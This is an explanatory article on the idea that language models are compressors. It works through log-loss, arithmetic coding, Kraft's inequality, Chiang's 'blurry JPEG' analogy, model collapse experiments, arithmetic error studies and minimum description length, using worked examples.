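# Language models as lossy compressors of their training data and the world

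## What it means to call a language model a compressor

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Data compression means recording the same information in fewer bits. The two have been linked since Claude Shannon founded information theory in the 1940s, because a program that predicts text well can also be used to encode it in fewer bits. In recent years, many people have described a language model as a compressed copy of its training text, or of the world that the text describes. They use this description to explain why models can reason, make things up, and handle text they have never seen. Whether those explanations are good depends on what "compressor" means in them, and people use the word for at least three different things.

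### Tokens, bits and log-loss

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list, many of them pieces of words. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of English text for training models, contains 3,059 billion tokens in 2,318 billion words, or about four tokens for every three words. The text takes up 11,519 gigabytes, so a token averages about 3.8 bytes. A byte is eight bits and holds one character of plain English.

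Developers start with a network whose adjustable numbers, the parameters or weights, are random. They run the training corpus through it, and at every position the network gives a probability to each token on the list. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly, so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. This is next-token prediction, and developers call the whole stage pretraining. The score that pretraining pushes down is the log-loss, also called cross-entropy. Take a text of $n$ tokens, and let $q_t$ be the probability that the model gave to token number $t$ on the strength of the tokens before it. The log-loss is then

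$$L = \frac{1}{n}\left(\log_2 \frac{1}{q_1} + \log_2 \frac{1}{q_2} + \cdots + \log_2 \frac{1}{q_n}\right).$$

The less probable a token is under the model, the more bits it takes to encode. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. The log-loss is the average number of bits per token.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model from Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre. Its vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, or 2 to the power 17, so a model that spread its probability evenly would need 17 bits to encode each token. A test version with 3 billion parameters reached a loss of 1.843 after 100 billion tokens. Developers normally calculate loss with natural logarithms, and in base 2 this is about 2.7 bits per token.

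A technique called arithmetic coding can use a language model's probabilities to compress a text into a file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the theorem that the length of this file in bits is almost exactly the model's total loss on the text, which is the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave each token. A model with a lower loss on some text can therefore store that text in fewer bits, a conclusion that *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also draws.

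The entropy of a source is the smallest average number of bits per symbol that any lossless code can reach for it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. A code that treats the second coin as fair still uses 1 bit per toss, wasting about 0.53 bits because its probabilities are wrong. Nobody knows the true probabilities of text, so nobody can calculate its entropy directly. Any model's average loss over the source is only an upper bound on it.

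Pretraining yields a base model, which does little except continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, which means training it further on instructions with good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for correct solutions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented every stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the family's post-training, less than a hundredth as many. Post-training still matters here because training on rewards does not minimize log-loss, so explanations based on compression apply most directly to base models.

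### Lossless and lossy

Lossless compression encodes data in fewer bits and can restore the original exactly. ZIP archives use it because even one changed digit can make a spreadsheet wrong. Lossy compression makes files smaller still by discarding some of the data, so it can restore only an approximation. An MP3 file leaves out parts of the sound that listeners barely hear. A 640-megabyte compact disc holds about an hour of uncompressed music, less than two hours of losslessly compressed music, or about seven hours of medium-quality MP3s.

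There are fewer short files than long ones, so no lossless program can shorten every input, and one that shortens some files must lengthen others. It works only to the extent that its built-in assumptions fit the data. A lossy method also relies on assumptions, but it requires a decision about what information to discard as well. The designers of MP3 based that decision on studies of human hearing, whereas nobody made it for language models.

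### Three claims in one sentence

Claim (a), the coding claim, is that a model joined to a coding program makes a lossless compressor. The sender runs the model over a text and the coder writes a file. The receiver runs the same model, reads the file, and gets the text back letter for letter. This works for any text the tokenizer can represent, since bad predictions only make the file longer. Delétang and colleagues did it with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and brought a billion bytes of English Wikipedia down to 8.9% of their size. The common program gzip got to 32.3%. (Neither the theorem nor the 8.9% counts the model, which is about fourteen times as large as the text it was compressing.)

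When a language model is used to compress a text, the compressed text is a file separate from the model. The model does not need to have been trained on the text, and the receiver needs the file to tell which text the sender had.

Claim (b), the copy claim, is that the parameters are themselves a lossy compressed copy of the training corpus. Anything the model can reproduce from the corpus has to come from the parameters alone. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about these systems, called a language model "a lossy encyclopedia". His example was a complaint that a model could not write a starter project for a specific microcontroller board and display. He replied that this was a question for a lossless encyclopedia, and that the solution was to give the model a correct example to work from.

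Claim (c), the world claim, is that the parameters compress whatever produced the corpus, such as people, places and physical processes. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made this claim in March 2023 in a conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang. According to the transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he argued that a network that compresses the correlations in text really well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". NVIDIA's report of the event, *AI Opener*, contains the same phrase.

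Suppose a corpus contains many tables of past eclipses. A lossy copy of the corpus would hold some of the dates, perhaps with a few errors. A compressed model of the world would instead hold something equivalent to the orbits of the earth and moon, so it could give the date of an eclipse that no table lists.

The coding claim is a theorem, so it holds even if the other claims fail. The copy claim and the world claim are about what the parameters contain. Both can be partly right about the same model, which might have memorized many passages and also learned some real regularities. People often cite the theorem to support the world claim, but the theorem doesn't establish what the parameters contain.

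### How much room there is

If an open model's training token count is published, anyone can calculate how much of the corpus its parameters could possibly hold. Outsiders cannot do this for most commercial models, and Soldaini and colleagues complained that developers often do not disclose even the size of the corpus. The smaller Apertus model has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes in the 2-byte format its developers trained in. Its training corpus was 15 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at about 4 bytes per token, which is 3,750 times the size of the parameters. The parameters can store 128 billion bits, or about 0.0085 bits per training token.

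The 4 bytes are rough. Dolma's English web pages come to about 4.0 bytes a token and its computer code to about 2.5, and some 40% of the Apertus corpus is not in English. But the last figure, bits of storage per token, does not depend on that estimate at all. The same sum for other open models uses token counts from Ettinger and colleagues for Olmo 3, from *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) for Alibaba's Qwen3, and from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) for Meta's largest Llama:

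| Model | Parameters | Size at 2 bytes each | Pretraining tokens | Bits of storage per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8.2 billion | 16.4 GB | 36 trillion | 0.004 |
| Apertus 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 15 trillion | 0.009 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 14 GB | 5.9 trillion | 0.019 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 15 trillion | 0.075 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 64 GB | 5.5 trillion | 0.093 |
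| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 15.6 trillion | 0.42 |

The Apertus test model needed about 2.7 bits per token. Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, which is about the same rate if we assume Dolma's ratio of bytes to tokens. At that rate, a lossless file of the Apertus corpus would take about 5 terabytes, about 300 times the size of the 8B model, so the smaller models cannot have kept their corpora whole. For Llama 3.1 405B, the compressed corpus would be only about six times the size of the model, and probably less, since a model that large predicts better and would need fewer bits. It still cannot hold everything, but a much larger model or a smaller corpus could close the gap.

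The calculation makes a generous assumption, that all 16 bits of each parameter record the corpus. Sixteen bits is only the upper limit set by the file format, and measuring what a parameter holds in practice takes experiments with planted facts. However, repetition in the corpus reduces the amount of information a model would need to store. Web pages copy one another, and Ettinger and colleagues note that a training mix may use the same data more than once. Still, for Apertus 8B to hold a complete copy, all but about one token in 300 would have to be repetition.

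An archive also grows when somebody adds to it, but a language model can be trained on more data without getting larger. For the successor, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers continued pretraining the same 8B model on roughly 4 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio. They kept the architecture, so the new material had to fit into about the same number of parameters as the old.

A model could still store some text whole, because 0.0085 bits per token is only an average. Dolma includes about 56,000 books from Project Gutenberg, 6 billion tokens in all. At 2.7 bits per token, they would take up 2 gigabytes, an eighth of the size of an 8B model. The parameters are needed for other things too, and no one thinks training uses an eighth of them to store these books, but there is clearly room for some of the books if training gives them more bits per token than average.

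A language model reproduces some texts more closely than others. Hernández-Cano and colleagues gave Apertus the openings of passages from Gutenberg books and compared its continuations with the originals, on a scale where unseen text scores about 0.18 and a perfect copy scores 1. Out of 10,672 probes, 22 scored 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from works that appear many times on the web, such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the US Constitution. The developers had tried to prevent this entirely by using the Goldfish loss, a variant of log-loss that leaves 2% of tokens out of the score so that the model never learns a passage without gaps. But copies of the famous texts with different line breaks had different gaps, so together they covered the whole passage. Models trained with ordinary log-loss have no such protection, so 22 is a poor guide to how much they keep.

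### Explaining and restating

A small model can be at best a lossy copy of its training data. This follows from the sizes of the model and the data, so it would be just as true of a terrible model. Many claims about compression have the same problem. A description explains a model's behavior if it predicts something that could have turned out otherwise. If it holds for every model trained on log-loss, good or bad, it only restates the training objective.

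The coding claim fails the test on its own. It is true both of language models that answer questions and of models that don't, so it can't explain the difference. Delétang and colleagues trained a network of only 200,000 parameters on Wikipedia text. Combined with a coder, it compressed Wikipedia to 30.9% of its original size but expanded images to 194%, and it is still a lossless compressor. Even a model that has learned nothing compresses English, using 17 bits per token instead of the roughly 30 in raw text, but only because the tokenizer has already done some compression.

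In a measurement made with the same tools, Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained on text, compressed the images to 53.4% of their original size. It could easily have failed to compress them, as the tiny network did, so we learn something about Llama 2 from this result that we could not learn from the theorem.

The claim that a language model is a lossy copy of its training corpus can be tested once we specify which parts of the corpus are lost. Willison does this at least loosely. He predicts trouble with very specific details, which would be wrong if a model were as reliable about obscure display drivers as about capital cities. The claim that a model compresses the world implies that it will get cases right that its corpus does not contain, and that something in the network corresponds to the process behind the text. This could also be false, since a network could conceivably reach a low loss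 on surface patterns alone. Saying that a model made up a reference because it is a lossy compressor does not explain the error unless we can also say which references it will invent and which it will not, because every model of that size is lossy even when it gets the reference right.

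## The argument by analogy and the "blurry JPEG of the web"

The best-known version of the copy claim comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. His essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* appeared in the New Yorker in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT was released. Chiang argued by analogy and made no measurements, but he worked out the analogy in enough detail that other people can test parts of it.

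### From a photocopier to a chatbot

Chiang starts with a German construction company in 2013. Workers there copied a floor plan on a Xerox machine, and three rooms of different sizes all came out labelled 14.13 square metres. The computer scientist David Kriesel investigated and described the problem in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. He had switched text recognition off, so it couldn't have caused the errors. To save space, the machine's software cut the image of the page into small patches, grouped the patches that looked alike, and stored only one per group. If two different numbers landed in the same group, one of them came out as the other. The errors were the same on every run on one machine but varied between runs on another.

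The loss in the Xerox case was accidental. Pattern matching can be lossless if the software also stores how each image patch differs from its stand-in, and Kriesel concluded that Xerox had left this step out. Xerox at first told customers that the factory settings were safe, then confirmed an eight-year-old bug and issued an update that removed the pattern matching. A language model much smaller than its corpus cannot be fixed this way. The case still supports Chiang's point, because people distrust an over-compressed photo when it looks bad, but the wrong digits in the copied floor plan were perfectly sharp.

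Chiang then asks you to imagine that you are about to lose the internet forever and want to save all its text on a private server that has room for 1% of it. No lossless method can compress the text that much. But with unlimited computing power, a program could find very subtle statistical regularities in the text and store those instead. You could no longer search for an exact quotation, because the exact words weren't saved, so you add an interface that answers questions with the gist. Chiang says this sounds a lot like ChatGPT. Pixel Envy's *Large Language Models Are Blurry JPEGs of the Web* quotes him as writing that "if you're looking for an exact sequence of bits, you won't find it".

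One per cent is a good estimate of the size of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B relative to its training text, but it is far too high for a small model. Chiang argues that if a program discards 99% of a text, we should expect it to make up much of what it returns. The 99% figure overstates the loss, because most of what is discarded is redundancy. If the whole web can be compressed without loss to 8.9% of its size, as Wikipedia was with Llama 2 7B, then shrinking it further to 1% discards roughly eight ninths of the information. That loss is still large enough to support his conclusion.

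Chiang then uses the analogy to explain why ChatGPT seems clever. We suspect that a student who recites the textbook word for word has memorized it, and we assume that a student who uses her own words understands it. A lossy copy of the web can't recite, so it has to paraphrase, and Chiang thinks we mistake this for understanding. He's right that paraphrase alone is weak evidence of understanding. But it doesn't follow that ChatGPT understands nothing, since a system that did understand the material would paraphrase too.

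Chiang calls hallucinations compression artifacts. Like the room labels, they are plausible enough that you only catch them by checking the original. Testing this requires separate experiments on which facts models get wrong. The Apertus probes showed that his claim about exact sequences is false as stated, and researchers have recovered long stretches of books from other models. His claim about arithmetic and his test for the quality of a model's output remain to be examined.

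### Has the model found the rule?

Chiang points out that the best way to compress a file of a million worked sums would be to derive the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. GPT-3, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, had clearly not done this. It answered nearly all two-digit problems correctly but only about 10% of five-digit ones. The web is full of explanations of how to carry the one, but GPT-3 could not apply them. Chiang concluded that it had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic.

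In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of 2025 on much longer sums, using 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asking for only the answer. Five-digit sums are no longer the problem, but every model working without a calculator fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew, and most made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Newer flagships may do better.

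The kinds of errors matter more here than how many there are. Two kinds account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the first, the model shifts one number a few places sideways before adding. In the second, which Bie and colleagues call a close carry error, the model carries a one when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Close carry errors seem to occur independently, with a fixed probability at each such column. A fifty-digit sum has about ten columns that total 9 or 10, so a model that made this error on 5% of them would get about 60% of these sums right.

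A model that only remembered sums would not fail like this, since hardly any fifty-digit sums have ever been written down. These models have something that works like long addition but is unreliable, partly because of the tokenizer. GPT-5's tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of three digits, and GPT-5 does better when the number of digits is a multiple of three.

But Chiang's word "approximation" isn't far off either. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) describe an explanation of such errors in which the network represents the carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it, so a little noise makes it round close cases the wrong way. They gave 16,991 multiplications to small open models and found errors that look even more like approximation. Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the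 tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Similar models from Google and Meta did not show this pattern, though they were right less than 30% of the time and may have been close to guessing.

A model can avoid the problem by running code. In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run programs, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or miscopying the result. So it can write the calculator program that Chiang's ideal compressor would have contained. This doesn't show that the model follows such a program when it adds without code, and its errors there suggest that it does so only roughly. GPT-3's failure was real, but Chiang was wrong if he took it as a limit on what training on text can produce.

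### Copies of copies

Before GPT-4 was released, Chiang predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep text written by language models out of GPT-4's training data. He said this would be "unintentional confirmation" of the analogy, because a JPEG loses more of the picture each time you resave it. He also proposed judging a model's quality by whether the company is willing to train its next model on the current one's output. OpenAI never published what went into GPT-4, so outsiders can't check the prediction, but researchers can test what happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models.

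Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, did this with OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then had it read 64 tokens at a time and write the next 64 until it had produced an artificial corpus as large as the real one. They trained each later generation on the corpus written by the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The average damage was less severe. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read the curves as levelling off at a perplexity 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the log-loss in bits, so this is about 0.2 to 0.6 extra bits per token. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the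 original data into each generation, the damage was minor.

They call the degradation model collapse, and they show that it would happen even to a model that learned its data perfectly. Suppose one article in 10,000 mentions a certain village, and the model writes 10,000 articles. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the village, and then the next model, trained on those articles, can't learn about it. Rare things therefore disappear first, and later models can't recover them.

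But the original data can be kept when model output is added. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small models from scratch on 470 million tokens of children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, the loss on unseen stories rose with every generation. When they added the output to all the earlier data instead, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger volume of data was not the reason, since models still got worse when trained on a growing amount of purely synthetic text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data was model output.

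They got a less reassuring result with a different type of model that generates faces. Keeping the original photos slowed the damage but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

Researchers still disagree about how worried to be, partly because they mean different things by collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under some, any loss of quality counts, while under others the error has to grow without limit. They also object that many papers assume developers throw away all their old data each round, which no laboratory does. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows in a statistical model that collapse is unavoidable when training on synthetic data alone, but avoidable with a mixture of real and synthetic data if the synthetic part stays below a maximum. *When Does Model Collapse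 Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) attributes collapse to unstable sources, so a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that other model learned from stable data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when collapse is avoided, accumulating synthetic text alongside the real data can leave a model worse than one trained only on the real data.

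Developers train new models on synthetic data anyway. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe this as an established response to the shrinking supply of fresh text. So the output is good enough by Chiang's criterion, at least when developers mix it with human text.

The collapse experiments fit Chiang's analogy, since copies of copies do get worse and keeping the original prevents most of the harm. But they also fit many other explanations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the same kind of collapse happens to a bell curve repeatedly fitted to samples from itself. You could call a bell curve a lossy copy of its sample, but then the result isn't specific to language models.

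### Concentrate, simulators, zip files

A week after the essay, the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity published a reply, *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), which compares training to making orange juice concentrate. It treats everything people have written as one random draw from everything they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from the juice, and the chatbot adds some randomness back.

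There is a mathematical idea behind this. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a text $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. You can also describe $x$ in two parts, with a program $p$ that specifies a set of $m$ texts and a number that says which of them is $x$. For the right $p$,

$$|p| + \log_2 m \approx K(x),$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program in bits. Suppose there are $2^{1000}$ equally good Wikipedia articles about the Moon. It takes 1,000 bits to single out the one on the site, and a model that only has to explain the Moon can do without all of them. On this view ChatGPT isn't trying to recreate the original article at all, so departing from it is no error.

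Filling gaps with plausible text works well for wording and badly for facts. There are many good ways to word a biography but only one correct date of birth, and a model that fills in the date the way it fills in wording will add a plausible one. A reader made the related point under the post that the "original picture" in Chiang's analogy is the knowledge and grammar in the text, which ChatGPT does try to recreate.

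Domenic Denicola, a software engineer, wanted to replace the JPEG analogy with one from "Simulators", an essay by a writer known as Janus. In this analogy, a language model is an engine that simulates characters, and ChatGPT is the engine tuned to play one long-winded, politically neutral assistant. Denicola objects to summing up a system by its training objective. By the same logic, he says, people in conversation are "just" moving their muscles in ways that maximize their expected number of offspring.

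Denicola's picture is mostly about what a model does when it runs, and Chiang's is about what it stores, so both could be right. But their predictions sometimes differ. Denicola says that the default assistant could fail a simple word problem that the same model got right when asked to play a college algebra teacher. The JPEG picture doesn't predict this, because the detail in a JPEG doesn't depend on who opens it.

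Other people have also described language models as lossy compression, using various analogies. In his 2023 talk *Intro to Large Language Models*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described Llama 2 70B as about 10 terabytes of internet text compressed into a 140-gigabyte file. He rounded the ratio to 100 to one (it is closer to 70) and compared the result to a JPEG rather than a ZIP. In his 2025 talk *How I Use LLMs*, he called a chatbot a one-terabyte zip file, though a lossy one. The same year, Willison proposed the "lossy encyclopedia", which he introduced as the latest in a collection of "questionable analogies".

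Chiang used the compression analogy to argue that ChatGPT's output is a poor starting point for writers, while Karpathy and Willison use it to give practical advice about when to rely on a model's memory.

### What the photocopier can prove

The Xerox machines show that a device can store less than the whole page, produce a sharp copy, and still introduce errors where nobody would think to look. A precise, fluent error therefore need not come from a lie or a fault in the text. But the photocopier example doesn't establish that ChatGPT's errors arise in the same way. You would expect invented references if ChatGPT were like a blurry copy, but also if it were like reconstituted juice or a simulated scholar whose papers don't exist.

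We can choose between these pictures by testing where their predictions differ. If Chiang is right, a model should lose the details that took up the least space in its training text, regardless of who is asking. If the concentrate picture is right, the model should be least exact wherever the text could easily have been different, even about well-known subjects. If Denicola is right, the same question should get better or worse answers depending on the character the model is playing. None of the three predicts how much a model loses, and measuring that takes a quantitative definition of compression. *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, a paper from Princeton, claims to make such a measurement. It calls the compression idea old, "implicit in the very idea of a 'model'", and claims to be the first to show quantitatively that compression happens during pretraining.

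## The proof that prediction and compression are equivalent

Quantitative accounts of language models as compressors start from the source coding theorem, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. If a model gives a text $x$ the probability $p(x)$, a sender can encode $x$ in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. If the model's probabilities are the true ones, no lossless code does better on average. The proof is short and relies mostly on the fact that there are few short codes.

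### Rationing short codes

Suppose a source produces the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. A fixed-length code uses two bits for every letter. A code that writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 averages 1.75 bits per letter. The receiver can tell where each letter ends without separators, because no codeword is the beginning of another. Codes with this property are called prefix codes.

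It would be nice to give B a one-bit codeword too. The only one left is 1, though, and then every possible codeword for C or D would begin with a codeword already in use. In general, a codeword of $\ell$ bits takes up all the longer strings that begin with it, which is a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of all strings. Two codewords can't take up the same string, so the fractions for a whole code can't add up to more than 1:

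$$2^{-\ell_1} + 2^{-\ell_2} + \cdots \le 1.$$

This is Kraft's inequality, which Leon Kraft proved in 1949. For the code above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, the maximum allowed, so nobody can shorten one of its codewords without lengthening another. As TU Berlin's *Prefix Codes and Kraft's Inequality* explains, Brockway McMillan showed in 1956 that the same limit applies to every code a receiver can decode without ambiguity, even one without the prefix property.

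Positive numbers that add up to at most 1 behave like probabilities. Every code therefore implies a set of probabilities, $2^{-\ell}$ for a codeword of $\ell$ bits, and the two-bit code amounts to a bet that all four letters are equally likely. The correspondence also runs the other way, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out: any probabilities $q(x)$ define a code with lengths $-\log_2 q(x)$, give or take a bit for rounding. Now compare the average length of such a code with the entropy of a source whose true probabilities are $p(x)$:

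$$\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{q(x)} - \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)} = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\ge\; -\log_2\sum_x q(x) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The middle step holds because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the last step is Kraft's inequality. So no code has an average length below the entropy, and a code reaches the entropy only if the probabilities implied by its codeword lengths match the true ones. In the example, the entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, and the two-bit code uses 0.25 bits more because its implied probabilities don't match the true ones.

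### Coding a message by hand

Each codeword must be a whole number of bits long, which wastes space on predictable text. A letter with probability 0.9 ideally takes only 0.15 bits, but its codeword must be at least one bit long. Arithmetic coding, which Richard Pasco and Jorma Rissanen developed independently in 1976, avoids this waste by giving the whole message a single codeword.

Take a model that always gives A the probability 0.75 and B the probability 0.25. The coder starts with all the numbers from 0 to 1 and reserves the lowest three quarters of them for messages that begin with A. With each letter of the message it keeps that letter's share of the interval and divides it again in the same proportions. For the message AAB it goes like this:

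| Letter | Interval after this letter | Width |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A | 0 to 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| B | 0.421875 to 0.5625 | 0.140625 |

The final interval has width 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, the probability of the message. The coder now writes a string of bits that identifies a number in this interval. The binary number 0.0111 is 0.4375 in decimal, and every number whose binary digits begin this way lies between 0.4375 and 0.5, inside the interval. So the file is 0111.

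The decoder has the file and the same model but no text. The file stands for 0.4375, which is below 0.75, so the first letter is A. The decoder divides the interval from 0 to 0.75 at 0.5625, finds the number below that too, and writes a second A. Then it divides the interval from 0 to 0.5625 at 0.421875. This time the number is above the dividing line, so the third letter is B. (It also has to know when to stop, so the sender either states the length or ends with a special symbol.)

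The probabilities can change from letter to letter, because the decoder has already recovered everything before the current position and can run the model on that text to get the probabilities the encoder used. Delétang and colleagues encode the string AIXI in 7 bits instead of the usual 32, using a model in which the letter I has probability 0.3 at the start and 0.6 after an A.

The coder used four bits for AAB, one more than writing 0 for A and 1 for B would take. The ideal length was 2.83 bits, and the extra length came from having to use a string of whole bits that fits inside the interval. But this adds less than two bits however long the message is. In a message with 15 A's and 5 B's, each A ideally takes 0.415 bits under the same model and each B takes 2, for a total of 16.2 bits. With a model that gives both letters probability 0.5, the total is 20 bits. With one that has the probabilities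 backwards, giving A 0.25, it is 32.1, so a bad enough model makes the file longer than simply writing one bit per letter.

The same argument works for any model and any text. With $q_t$ again standing for the probability of token number $t$, the final interval has width $q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$, and the length of the file in bits is

$$-\log_2 (q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n) = \log_2\frac{1}{q_1} + \log_2\frac{1}{q_2} + \cdots + \log_2\frac{1}{q_n} = nL,$$

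plus less than two bits for the whole message, where $L$ is the log-loss. A book of 100,000 tokens that a model predicts at 2.7 bits per token becomes a file of 270,000 bits, and rounding accounts for at most two of them. Real computers work with limited precision, which adds a little more, but Delétang and colleagues calculate that this is negligible too.

The decoder needs exactly the same probabilities as the encoder. This is hard to guarantee because graphics processors round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total. Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, explain that even a tiny mismatch can make the decoder choose a wrong token. Because that token becomes part of the context for later predictions, the rest of the text is garbled. Their method rounds the probabilities into bins and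 sends some extra information so that both machines use the same values. This makes the file slightly longer, but the method still compressed text far better than standard tools.

### Turning gzip into a language model

The equivalence also holds in the other direction. If every code implies probabilities, then so does any lossless compressor, including one whose designers never thought about prediction. Let $\ell(x)$ be the length in bits of the compressed version of $x$, and let $xb$ be the same text with one more character $b$ at the end. The probability that the compressor implicitly gives to $b$ is

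$$P(b \mid x) = 2^{\ell(x) - \ell(xb)}.$$

If adding an "e" makes the compressed file 2 bits longer, "e" has probability 1/4. If adding a "q" makes it 10 bits longer, "q" has probability 1/1,024. In practice you have to rescale these numbers so that they add up to 1. To generate text, you can pick a character at random according to the probabilities, add it to the text, and repeat. If the compressor always finds the shortest program that prints the text, the same method gives Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no computer can run.

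Delétang and colleagues generated text with gzip, which shortens files mainly by finding repeated strings. They gave it 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords, ending in the middle of a sentence about hereditary peers, and had it generate the next 100 bytes. One continuation contains the string "iswfommeeaa are nombban". The smallest version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, with a billion parameters, continued the same text with "she may, but does not have to, step down from the House of Lords".

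Gzip produces gibberish partly because it predicts English worse than Chinchilla does. The method also tries one byte at a time, whereas gzip saves space by pointing back to whole repeated strings, so a long repetition that would compress very well may never get started. Errors accumulate too, because each bad character becomes part of the text that gzip has to continue. The theorem guarantees that a good compressor gives high probability to the text that really came next, but Delétang and colleagues point out that it gives no strong guarantee that text sampled from the compressor will be good.

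### Who pays for the model

The count of 16.2 bits for the 20-letter message is based on a receiver who already knows the model. If the receiver doesn't, the sender has to convey it somehow, and information theorists have two main ways of counting the extra bits. Both belong to the minimum description length principle, which rates a model by the number of bits needed for the data and the model together. The principle goes back to a 1978 paper by Rissanen, one of the inventors of arithmetic coding.

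A two-part code sends the model first and then the data:

$$\text{total length} = \ell(\theta) + \log_2\frac{1}{q_\theta(x)},$$

where $\ell(\theta)$ is the number of bits it takes to state the parameters $\theta$. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes that the sender has to choose a finite precision, since a parameter with endless decimals would take endless bits. In the example, the sender could announce the share of A's as one of the 21 fractions from 0/20 to 20/20, which takes 4.4 bits. The total is then 20.6 bits, and the sender would have done better to use no model. With 2,000 letters in the same proportions, the announcement takes 11 bits and the total is 1,634 bits instead of 2,000.

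In a prequential code, from "predictive" and "sequential", the sender and receiver agree in advance on a way of learning, so the sender never transmits the parameters. Suppose they agree that the probability of A is always the number of A's so far plus one, divided by the number of letters so far plus two. The first letter then has a 1/2 probability of being A, and if it is, the second has a 2/3 probability of being A. The receiver can calculate the same probabilities because it has already decoded the earlier letters. Under this rule, a sequence of 15 A's and 5 B's takes 18.3 bits, whatever the order. That is fewer bits than the two-part code uses, and the receiver still knows the share of A's at the end.

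The regret is the difference between the 18.3 bits the sender used and the 16.2 bits that the best-fitting model would have needed in hindsight. Yang and colleagues treat it as the bits needed to describe the model. The sender encoded only letters, not parameters, but used 2.1 extra bits because the early predictions were poor. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* gives a rule of thumb for simple models with $k$ parameters and $N$ observations. The regret is about $\frac{k}{2}\log_2 N$ bits, which gives 2.2 bits here. The rule's assumptions suit models of coins and dice, but neural networks usually violate them.

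The choice of code matters a lot for neural networks. Blier and Ollivier (2018) tested both codes on image labels in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. The receiver has the 50,000 small photographs in the standard CIFAR-10 collection but doesn't know which of ten labels, such as "ship" or "frog", goes with each. Sending the labels without any model takes 166,000 bits. Sending a network with a million parameters at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as much, so a two-part code that includes the network is far longer than one that uses no model. Even networks that other researchers had compressed to run on phones took far more than 166,000 bits.

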